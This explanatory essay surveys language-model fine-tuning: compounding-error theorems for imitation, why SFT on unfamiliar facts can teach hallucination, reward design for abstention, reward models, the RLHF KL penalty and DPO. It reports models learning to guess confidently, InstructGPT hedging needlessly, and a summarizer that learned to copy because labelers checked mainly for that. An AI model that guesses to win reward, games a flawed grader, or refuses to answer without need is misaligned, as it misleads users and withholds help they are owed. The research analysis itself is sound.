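Total error grew faster than length, at a rate Arora and colleagues describe as nearly quadratic. Perplexity on real articles correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with the average error on correct prefixes, but its correlation with the error per token on the model's own prefixes was only 0.40. A developer who watches only the loss on held-out text could therefore miss this growth in error.

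The excess is real but small compared with the worst case. At 500 tokens, the quadratic bound would allow a total error 500 times what it would be if errors did not compound. The totals in the table are only 1.25 to 1.7 times that level.

It is also unclear how much the excess matters to readers. Arora and colleagues judged the texts by repetition and variety of vocabulary, without human ratings. A temperature of 1.2 scores best by their measure, but the sample they print at that setting describes General Grant being arrested at a "Battle of Camp Amish". They attribute the repetitive loops of greedy decoding to exposure bias, but the loops may instead cause the excess, because two models may well predict different continuations for a text that has repeated one sentence five times. The stand-in, itself a small language model, had not been trained on such text either. They also acknowledge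 a 2019 study by He and colleagues, which found that language models can recover from their own mistakes.

The stand-in is less of a problem in distillation, where a small student model learns to copy a larger teacher, because the teacher's probabilities are the target by definition. *DistillLens* (2026) applies Arora and colleagues' measure to distillation. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compared a student's total error on supplied prefixes with its total error on prefixes it had written itself, using 1,000 examples held out of training. The gap widened as responses got longer, which confirms that a model does worse on its own prefixes. It doesn't show that errors build up, because a constant extra error per token would also widen the gap.

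### When the model can match the demonstrator

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra showed that plain imitation need not get worse with length at all. They assume that training uses the likelihood loss and that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Let n be the number of complete demonstrations, N the number of candidate models that training chooses from, and R the highest possible score for a whole response. For an expert who always gives the same response to the same prompt, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

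expert's average score − model's average score ≤ 8R ln(2N/δ) / n

The length H does not appear. With a million candidates, a top score of 1, 14,000 demonstrations and δ set at 0.05, the gap is at most about 0.01, whether responses have 20 tokens or 20,000. (A real network has far more than a million possible settings, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

The proof uses the first point where the model and the expert would write different tokens. Until then both have written the same prefix, so it makes no difference whose prefix the model is continuing. The model can lose at most R, and only if the two differ somewhere. Ross and Bagnell start from the error per step, multiply it by H to get the chance of any mistake, and multiply by H again to get the loss. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance of any mistake directly from the number of complete demonstrations, which removes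 one factor of H. Scoring the whole response on a fixed scale removes the other.

The result requires the network to use the same parameters at every position, as language models do. If the expert varies, as human writers do, the guaranteed gap still does not depend on length, but it shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the same assumptions, no method in which the expert corrects the learner's own attempts, including DAgger, can do better in general.

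Their experiments partly agree with the theory. Networks that imitated an expert at a simulated walking task and an Atari game did not do noticeably worse when the tasks went from 50 to 500 steps. But in the one test with a language model, a small GPT-2-style network had to close a series of brackets in the right order, and it did worse on longer series. Foster and colleagues explain that longer bracket puzzles are harder and need a more complex model, and the size of the expert network's weights did grow with length. Under the theorem, length alone does not make imitation worse, but errors can still grow if a task gets harder as it gets longer. This could also be true of essays, since a long argument has more points to keep consistent.

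### When it cannot

For human text, it is a strong assumption that the model can reproduce the expert exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without it in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure the distance between the model's responses and the expert's by squared Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 when two distributions match to 2 when they have nothing in common. KL divergence, by contrast, can be infinite. In some cases, a model close to the expert exists, but likelihood training picks one whose distance is larger by a factor proportional to H.

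Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can have this problem, including those that methods like DAgger use. Another way of choosing the model would keep the factor constant, but it takes an impractical amount of computation.

In November 2026, a different Jiang from the one who surveyed SFT and reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between these results for a simple family of models. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example of the problem that is small enough to work through. The model writes H tokens, each a 0 or a 1, and has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. It receives one of two prompts:

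- The common prompt has probability 1 − 1/H. The right response is a series of fair coin flips. The model writes a 1 with probability σ(θ/√H), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).
- The rare prompt has probability 1/H. The right response is H ones in a row. The model writes a 1 with probability σ(θ).

When H = 100, θ = 0 is a better choice than θ = 1. At θ = 0, every token has a probability of 0.5, which is perfect for the common prompt but useless for the rare one. At θ = 1, the probability of a 1 rises to 0.525 on the common prompt and 0.731 on the rare one. This makes the common responses slightly worse and has no practical benefit on the rare prompt, because the chance of 100 ones in a row is still less than one in a trillion.

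Likelihood training nevertheless chooses θ = 1. The loss on the rare response falls from 69.3 to 31.3, and even after weighting by its probability of 1/100, that lowers the average loss by 0.38. The loss on the common responses rises by only 0.12. Longer responses don't change the outcome. The rare prompt becomes rarer, but each rare response has more tokens on which to save, and the two effects cancel. Working out the distances for two lengths gives:

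| Length H | Distance at θ = 0 | Distance at θ = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.06 | about 300 |

The problem comes from the logarithm's unlimited penalty, as with the sloppy demonstrations under forward KL. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization. Exposure bias plays no part either, because each token depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't matter whether the earlier tokens came from the model or the training data.

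Tao Jiang and colleagues then describe an efficient method that reduces the worst-case factor from H to about √H by giving less weight to whole responses that would change the parameters too much. For 10,000 tokens, the factor falls from 10,000 to roughly 100. They also prove that no efficient method that returns a model from the same family can do better in general, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. Both results concern models with two possible tokens and fixed features. A large network has billions of parameters and could easily treat the two prompts differently, so the theorem does not establish how much likelihood training harms a modern chatbot.

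### Does this count against supervised fine-tuning?

Together, the theorems suggest that the main issue is how closely a model can match its demonstrators, rather than how long its responses are. If the match can be close, SFT on enough good examples should work even for long responses, but otherwise SFT may choose a much worse model than the best available one. Some mismatch is likely because human demonstrators have knowledge and habits that a model may lack, but we cannot tell from worst-case theorems how large it is or whether readers would notice.

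Where exposure bias causes problems, reinforcement learning is only one way to address them. Any method that trains a model on its own samples, with a useful signal about what to do next, addresses the mismatch. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) does this with supervised learning, in a search system that retrieves passages one after another. A wrong passage stays in the query and can mislead every later search, so the system trains on the queries it produces. The dataset lists the passages needed for each question, so the right next step is known after any mistake, as DAgger requires.

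Open-ended writing has no such list, so a person or a stronger model would have to write a good continuation for each flawed draft. Scoring a finished response is often easier, which gives developers a practical reason to prefer reinforcement learning for this kind of writing. A test outside language suggests that scoring whole sequences can help where more imitation does not. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) measured how far a model of stock-market messages drifted from real data as it generated them. Further likelihood training made no clear difference to the build-up of error, but training against a critic, a network that scores whole sequences, reduced it by 26 per cent.

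Training on a model's own samples can also help when imitation is too hard. Foster and colleagues built a two-step task in which the expert's first move is very complicated but any mistake in it is easy to repair. A learner that only studies demonstrations needs very many of them to copy the first move, while one that practises the task can learn the repair instead. By analogy, a language model might never match a skilled writer's first sentence but still learn to continue from its own first sentence to a good answer.

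None of this requires the signal to come from people. The critic in the trading experiment was a network, and MIXER used an automatic score. Exposure bias is therefore a reason to train a model on its own text, but it does not explain why human preferences should be the standard for judging it.

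## Why training on correct answers can teach a model to invent facts

Neither a better loss nor practice with its own text would stop a model from stating things it does not know. SFT may even encourage this, as OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a talk in April 2023. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) described Schulman's argument the same month and went further, concluding that developers must use reinforcement learning for some questions.

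### Correct answers that the model lacks

In a talk reported by the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman described a base model as containing a store of facts from pretraining, and fine-tuning as teaching it how to use that store. Suppose a demonstration asks for the genre of Star Wars and answers "Sci-Fi". If the model already has this fact, it learns to answer questions from its store. Another demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answers "Solo". If that fact was missing from the pretraining text, the model has nothing to base the answer on, but training still raises the probability of "Solo". According to Schulman, the model then learns to give an answer whether or not it has the relevant fact. Researchers call the result hallucination, meaning false or unfounded statements that a model presents as fact.

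The argument assumes that the people who write demonstrations can't tell which facts the model has learned. Suppose they answer 95 per cent of questions and write "I don't know" for the other 5 per cent, and that the gaps in their knowledge are unrelated to the gaps in the model's. The model that best fits this data will output "I don't know" 5 per cent of the time, whether or not it has learned the relevant fact. It will therefore answer 95 per cent of the questions for which it lacks the facts, and fail to answer some that it could have answered correctly.

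The argument also assumes that a model carries the habit of producing a plausible answer over to new questions. Goldberg grants that a model might simply memorize that the film is called "Solo", which would do no harm. But developers want a model that can handle questions outside the training data, and there it can reuse the habit. Goldberg calls the argument provable, but it takes experiments to show whether models pick up this habit and how strongly.

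### Which requests the argument covers

Goldberg distinguishes three kinds of request. In the first, the user supplies a text and asks for something based on it, such as a summary or translation. In the second, the user asks for knowledge, such as the common causes of flu. In the third, the user asks for something creative, such as a story.

This argument applies only to requests for knowledge. When the prompt includes the text to work from, the demonstrator and the model have the same information, so a good demonstration doesn't require anything the model lacks. When the task is to write a story, the model is supposed to make things up.

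Many requests besides direct questions depend on facts. Contractors classed only 12.4 per cent of a sample of InstructGPT prompts as open question answering, but a request for a short biography, for example, counts as generation, and the result is useless if the dates are wrong. Long answers are also harder to judge because they usually mix true and false statements, according to The Decoder's report of Schulman's talk.

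### When guessing pays

Reinforcement learning can discourage guessing because a reward can treat a wrong answer as worse than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is:

p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answering pays when the chance of being right is above |
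|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A model might reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it answers everything, it gets about 64 right and 36 wrong. If it abstains on those 40, it gets 60 right and none wrong. With one point per correct answer and no penalty for errors, guessing scores about 64 and abstaining scores 60. If each error loses 3 points, guessing scores about −44, while abstaining still scores 60.

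For this to work, the model must have some internal sign of whether it knows an answer. Schulman thought models have one, at least for simple questions. The model must also sometimes say "I don't know", or there will be no such answers to reward. Goldberg therefore suggests starting with some supervised examples of abstaining. In Schulman's similar approach, demonstrations teach the model to express doubt, question a false premise or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so.

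Choosing the reward is difficult, and Goldberg warns that a model may learn to say "I don't know" too often. Human comparisons do not remove this difficulty. The Decoder reports Schulman's concern that OpenAI's reward model learned from rankings, which show which answer is better but not by how much. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0, a ranking that puts right answers first, abstentions second and wrong answers last fits a penalty of 0.1 or of 9 for a wrong answer. With the smaller penalty, the model would do best to answer whenever it was more than 9 per cent sure, and with the larger, only when it was more than 90 per cent sure. Labelers may also fail to notice that an answer is wrong, and may well then prefer it to an honest "I don't know".

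### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when fine-tuning data contains facts that are new to the model. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short factual questions from the Wikidata database.

They first had to find out which questions the model could already answer. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown. This applied to 36 per cent of the questions. One was "Where is Benedict located?" The right answer was Hubbard County, but the model generated Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

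They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 epochs, when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, it had learned most of the known facts in its training data but few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, and removing them from the data made little difference. After 50 epochs the model had learned everything, and the harm was large. This table compares models that Gekhman and colleagues trained on only one kind of fact:

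| Facts in the training data | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 epochs | Well-known facts, at the peak | Well-known facts, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Long training cannot be the whole cause, because the models trained on familiar facts hardly changed. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula predicted accuracy well:

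accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole training set. If half the data is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy with this mixture fell from a peak of 43.0 per cent to 38.8 per cent after 50 epochs.

Accuracy also fell, though by less, on seven kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where an obscure town is could make a model worse at naming the founder of a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that were not based on what it knew.

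### Guessing or interference?

These results support Schulman's warning but don't exactly match the prediction. Schulman expected models to invent answers to questions they can't answer, but the most striking damage in the experiment was to facts that the base model reliably got right. In the main experiments, the training data never included "I don't know", so all the models, even those trained on familiar facts, learned to answer every question. The test counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, and it measured the additional harm from learning new facts, beyond the effect of this shared habit.

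Interference is another possible cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes Sun and colleagues' finding that once a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. A model that had learned that Benedict is in Hubbard County might then put other towns there too. This would explain why the model lost facts it had known, even if it had not learned a general habit of guessing.

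Other work gives more direct evidence of this habit. According to Gekhman and colleagues' summary, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, its response resembles the training responses to unfamiliar questions. If those responses were confident answers, the model will probably give one too.

Training on more accurate data can make a model less accurate. *FLAME*, by Lin, Gao and colleagues, reports that fine-tuning on more factual responses does not necessarily produce a more factual model. The paper compared demonstrations that a pretrained model had written from memory with ones it had written using retrieved documents. According to Gekhman and colleagues, training on the second set made the model less factual, probably because the documents introduced facts it did not have. This result is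 hard to explain if only the accuracy of the demonstrations matters.

Some commenters on Goldberg's page objected that fine-tuning can change the whole network, so it could add "Solo" to the model's knowledge just as pretraining would. Gekhman and colleagues' results partly support this, since their model eventually learned the new facts. But learning them took many passes over the data, and by then the model had become worse at other questions. Pretraining may not have the same side effects, because it covers far more text, often with the same fact in several places.

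### InstructGPT's mixed record

OpenAI's own results are harder to reconcile with the argument. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of its responses to closed-domain tasks, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that in a closed-domain task the model should use only the information in a given text. A summary that adds a detail missing from the article is a closed-domain hallucination.

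This comparison leaves out the SFT model, which did better than either. A table in OpenAI's announcement gives rates of 41.4 per cent for GPT-3, 7.8 per cent for the SFT model and 17.2 per cent for InstructGPT, across all model sizes combined. (The announcement's figure for InstructGPT is somewhat lower than the paper's.) Training on demonstrations alone cut the rate of invention by about four-fifths, and the later training on human feedback more than doubled it. A commenter on Goldberg's page raised this as an objection, and another replied that the SFT model's advantage appeared only at the largest size.

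The low rate for SFT does not contradict Schulman, because these tasks are grounded in a text. But the increase after RLHF contradicts the broader claim that human feedback makes models invent less. The instructions to labelers may partly explain the increase. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when they collected training data, and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

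TruthfulQA is closer to the kind of request that the argument covers. It consists of 817 short questions without a source text, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Other models graded the answers for truth and for whether they contained any information. Ouyang and colleagues tested each model with six worked examples in the prompt, and again with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The results for the 175-billion-parameter models were:

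| Model | True | True and informative | True, with the instruction | True and informative, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| RLHF only | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

The last two models both started from SFT and then went through reinforcement learning, but InstructGPT also continued to train on some pretraining text during that stage.

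The SFT model could abstain. With the instruction, 85.2 per cent of its answers were true, but most of those contained no information, and it gave fewer useful answers than it did without the instruction. This fits Schulman's view that demonstrations can teach a model how to express doubt but not when. Without the instruction, RLHF raised the share of true and informative answers from 27.1 per cent to about 70 per cent or more. This is the OpenAI result that best supports the argument.

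This evidence is still indirect, because TruthfulQA's questions are about popular myths, and a model that repeats a myth may be copying a claim that appeared often in its training data rather than filling a gap in its knowledge. The results also depend on the prompt, since InstructGPT gave fewer true answers than the SFT model when the prompt included the instruction. InstructGPT also hedged when it didn't need to. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

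### Matching demonstrations to the model

If the trouble comes from demonstrating facts that the model lacks, developers could find out what it knows and adjust the demonstrations. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing the unknown facts prevented most of the decline from long training. However, a model trained on facts that it sometimes got right did better overall than one trained on only the best-known facts, because it learned to handle questions about which it was less certain.

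They also kept the unknown questions, which made up half of the training questions in this test, but changed the answers to "I don't know". At the peak, the model trained on these relabelled examples answered 58.7 per cent of test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right, while the ordinary model answered everything and got 43.0 per cent right. Abstaining at random would have left accuracy on the answered questions near 43 per cent, so the first model had learned, from supervised examples alone, to recognize some of the questions it was likely to get wrong.

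As a share of all questions, the two models compare as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers but also some right ones. The relabelled model scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2 points. With a penalty of 3, it would still answer too often, because its accuracy of 61.8 per cent is below the 75 per cent threshold.

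This is a serious problem for Goldberg's claim that developers must use reinforcement learning. Developers can estimate what a model knows by sampling its answers and checking them, then use ordinary SFT. Gekhman and colleagues note that the makers of Llama 3 also matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. But the method takes a lot of computation. Sorting the full dataset took more than 15 million model runs, and it relied on short answers that a computer could compare with a key. A long demonstration may contain dozens of facts, only some of which the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues left that case to future work, and they tested only one language model.

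Matched SFT and reinforcement learning both use the model's own answers to find out where it fails. Goldberg counts any method that scores the model's answers as reinforcement learning, whatever the algorithm, and suggests that a second model could do the scoring by comparing each answer with one that a person wrote. The argument therefore favours training that takes account of what a particular model knows, whether or not that training uses human preferences.

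Reinforcement learning may still make better use of this information. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trained a model to correct or retract its own false statements, with rewards based on features inside the network instead of human judgments. In a test that also measured how often the model hallucinated in the first place, SFT on examples of corrections and retractions reduced hallucinations less than a third as much as reinforcement learning did. In a second test, the SFT model improved on the base model by 8 percentage points but was still more than 15 points behind reinforcement learning. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers did not fully evaluate the SFT model and its figures come from a single seed (the starting number for a program's random choices).

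### Rewards that encourage guessing

Reinforcement learning solves the problem only if its reward penalizes confident errors, and common grading methods do not. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the c = 0 case in the table of penalties, where a guess is worth making even if it has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Developers who train or select models by these scores will favour ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that the model can answer only when it is likely enough to be right.

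Tests of models that reason at length before they answer give mixed results. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared such models with their base models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. All four models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning became more accurate. Most of those trained with reinforcement learning alone became less accurate, and those trained only by SFT on a stronger model's output became less accurate on average. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of hallucination, because it doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

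*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning after comparing reasoning models with ordinary chat models, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on three tests of hallucination. The different starting points may explain some of the disagreement, since a chat model has already had fine-tuning that a base model lacks. In a sample of 200 answers, most errors came from faulty reasoning steps rather than missing facts.

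A reward can also encourage a model to report how sure it is. Rui Sun, in slides on *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper by Damani, Puri and colleagues, repeats the observation that language models tend to become overconfident after reinforcement learning. The paper's method has the model give a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. Let k be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

reward = k − (confidence − k)²

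If an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a model that gives a confidence of 0.6 receives an average reward of 0.36, while one that gives a confidence of 1 receives only 0.20. When the confidence matches the probability p that the answer is right, the average reward is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A user can then require higher confidence for medical questions than for a pub quiz. But the developer must know whether each answer is right to calculate the reward, and an answer key can't settle that for most advice or essays.

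## What human comparisons add to human examples

Advice and essays have no answer key, so developers rely on people's preferences or on models trained to predict them, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains. To collect preferences, they usually sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggled to give consistent numerical ratings, which is a practical reason to ask them to choose between responses instead. Comparisons were almost as useful as ratings in tests on artificial tasks. Meta used comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses from different versions of the model, and recorded whether their choice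 was significantly, slightly or only negligibly better.

### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

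Here exp(t) is e to the power t, and σ(t) is 1/(1 + exp(−t)). A reward model learns to estimate these scores. Developers usually build it from a copy of the SFT model, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training reduces this loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

| Difference in score | Chance that people choose the higher-scoring response | Loss if they do | Loss if they don't |
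|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

This is the likelihood objective again, but it maximizes the probability of people's choices instead of their words. Comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a survey for statisticians, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 10 points to every score would not change the probabilities of those choices, so the scores have no natural zero.

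The size of a difference in reward reflects how consistently people choose one response, not how much the choice matters. If 95 per cent of raters prefer a summary without a spelling mistake, the difference is 3 points. If only 73 per cent prefer a summary without an invented fact, because the others miss the error, the difference is 1 point. Touvron and colleagues partly corrected for this by training their reward model to leave a wider gap in reward when annotators called a response significantly better. Their final helpfulness model agreed with the annotators on 80.7 per cent of those pairs, but only 54.7 per cent of pairs where they saw a negligible difference.

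### Maximizing reward with a penalty for change

In the last stage of RLHF, the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. For a given prompt, let π be the policy and π₀ the starting model. Training tries to maximize:

average reward − β × D(π‖π₀)

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, as measured by reverse KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty stops the policy from settling on a single kind of response and keeps its text similar to the text on which the reward model was accurate. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to judge only the style of a story's continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent.

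In the 70/30 example, with a reward of 1 for good responses, 0 for sloppy ones and a β of 0.5, three possible policies compare as follows:

| Share of good responses | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 94.5% | 0.945 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The middle row is the best possible policy, which comes from the reweighting rule mentioned earlier. For each response y:

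π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, good responses contribute 0.7 × exp(2), or 5.17, to this sum and sloppy ones contribute 0.3. The probability of a good response is therefore 5.17/5.47, or 94.5 per cent.

To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward:

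r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z

Substituting this for the reward in the objective gives β ln Z − β × D(π‖π*). β ln Z does not depend on the policy, and KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when D(π‖π*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

A smaller β lets the reward change the policy more. The share of good responses would be 86 per cent with β at 1 and 99 per cent with β at 0.25. Unlike a lower sampling temperature, the reward also increases this share when good responses start in the minority. If only 30 per cent of the starting model's responses were good, a β of 0.5 would raise the share to 76 per cent, whereas a temperature of 0.5 could lower it to about 16 per cent.

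The formula also implies that the best policy can only reweight responses to which the starting model gives a nonzero probability. If excellent responses make up one in a thousand of the starting model's outputs and β is 0.5, they need to score about 3.5 points more than the rest to make up half of the policy's output. This is one reason to begin with SFT, which can make good responses common enough to be sampled and rewarded.

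No program can compute Z, which sums over every possible response, so developers approach the best policy in small steps. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Early RLHF usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each step. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues' policy still fell well short of the best possible one after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. They also adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers now tend to use a small, fixed β, and many omit the penalty when training reasoning models on answers a computer can check.

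### Training on comparisons directly

The same formula for the best policy leads to a method without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the expression for r(y) above. Z depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels out when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt:

r(A) − r(B) = β ln[π*(A)/π₀(A)] − β ln[π*(B)/π₀(B)]

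In the example, the best policy raises the good share from 0.7 to 0.945, which gives 0.5 × ln(0.945/0.7), or 0.15. It lowers the sloppy share from 0.3 to 0.055, which gives −0.85. These values differ by 1 point, which equals the difference in reward. A policy and its starting model therefore imply a set of reward differences, which are all the Bradley-Terry model uses.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, puts these implied differences into the reward model's loss:

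loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Training on this loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The adjustment is largest for pairs that the policy's implied scores put in the wrong order. Without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. DPO needs no new samples during training, so it takes less compute than RLHF. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that it did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, writing summaries and answering single messages.

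The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. With a limited number of comparisons, the two methods may still produce different policies.

### Early experiments with summaries

Researchers had already used human choices to train programs in simulated environments, and in 2019 two groups applied the idea to summaries. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) started with crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. Of the summaries that ROUGE rated as good, the workers rated only about 40 per cent as good. For a reward model trained on the workers' ratings, which did not use reference summaries, the figure was 56 per cent. The model did slightly better when trained to predict which of two summaries had the higher rating than when trained to predict the ratings.

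Böhm and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a system that picks out important sentences for a second component to rewrite. With the learned reward in place of ROUGE, average human ratings rose from 1.75 to 2.20, while ROUGE scores fell. The test used only 20 articles and three raters. The rewriting component had learned from reference summaries in the ordinary way, so comparisons only supplemented demonstrations here.

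Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labelers chose the best of four texts. For cheerful continuations of stories, 5,000 choices were enough to produce a model whose text people preferred to the original model's in 88 per cent of comparisons. People also preferred its text in 77 per cent of comparisons with a model whose reward came from a program that recognized positive product reviews.

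Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 choices by human labelers to train a model to summarize text, and it mostly learned to copy. On Reddit posts, 71 per cent of its sentences came straight from the source, and on news articles 98 per cent did. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles, but they liked its summaries slightly less than those made by copying the first three sentences of the source.

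Copying did make the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts from each model and found 26 accurate ones from the copying model but only 8 from a supervised model. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but not copying, and they suspected that some labelers checked mainly for copying because this was quick. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the labelers only 46 per cent of the time. They agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time, and chance agreement would be 25 per cent. The training had worked as intended, but it had taught the model a preference that its developers did not share. Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on this project, responded by training and monitoring their labelers much more closely.

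### Can a model write better than its demonstrators?

The best-known argument for comparisons is that people can often judge writing they could not produce themselves. Touvron and colleagues compare this to art, since many people who cannot paint can still criticize a painting. Liu, Shi and Sun argue that qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity are hard to capture in one ideal answer, but that a person who sees two answers can often say which is better in these respects.

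Many of the Llama 2 researchers at first preferred demonstrations. They began with public instruction datasets, but found much of the data low in quality or too uniform. Their results improved when they replaced millions of these examples with a much smaller set from their own contractors, which they stopped collecting at 27,540 examples. Quality still varied, and models trained on different suppliers' examples performed very differently. The researchers then compared 180 of the human responses with the SFT model's and found that the model's were often as good, so they decided to put more of their annotators' effort into preference comparisons.

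Touvron and colleagues argue that an SFT model learns the whole range of its annotators' writing, including the worst, and that the best annotators' ability sets an upper limit on its performance. They think annotators differ less when they compare responses than when they write them. A reward model can therefore learn to give low scores to poor responses, and the policy stops writing them. The policy may also write a response that no annotator would have written but that an annotator can still recognize as better.

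Human comparisons can train a model to do better than its demonstrations because its responses vary. If 5 per cent of them are better than anything in the demonstrations, a batch of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one. If a person or a reward model recognizes the better response, training can then move the model towards it. Touvron and colleagues trained the earlier versions of Llama 2-Chat in almost this way. They sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest and fine-tuned on it, much as in SFT.

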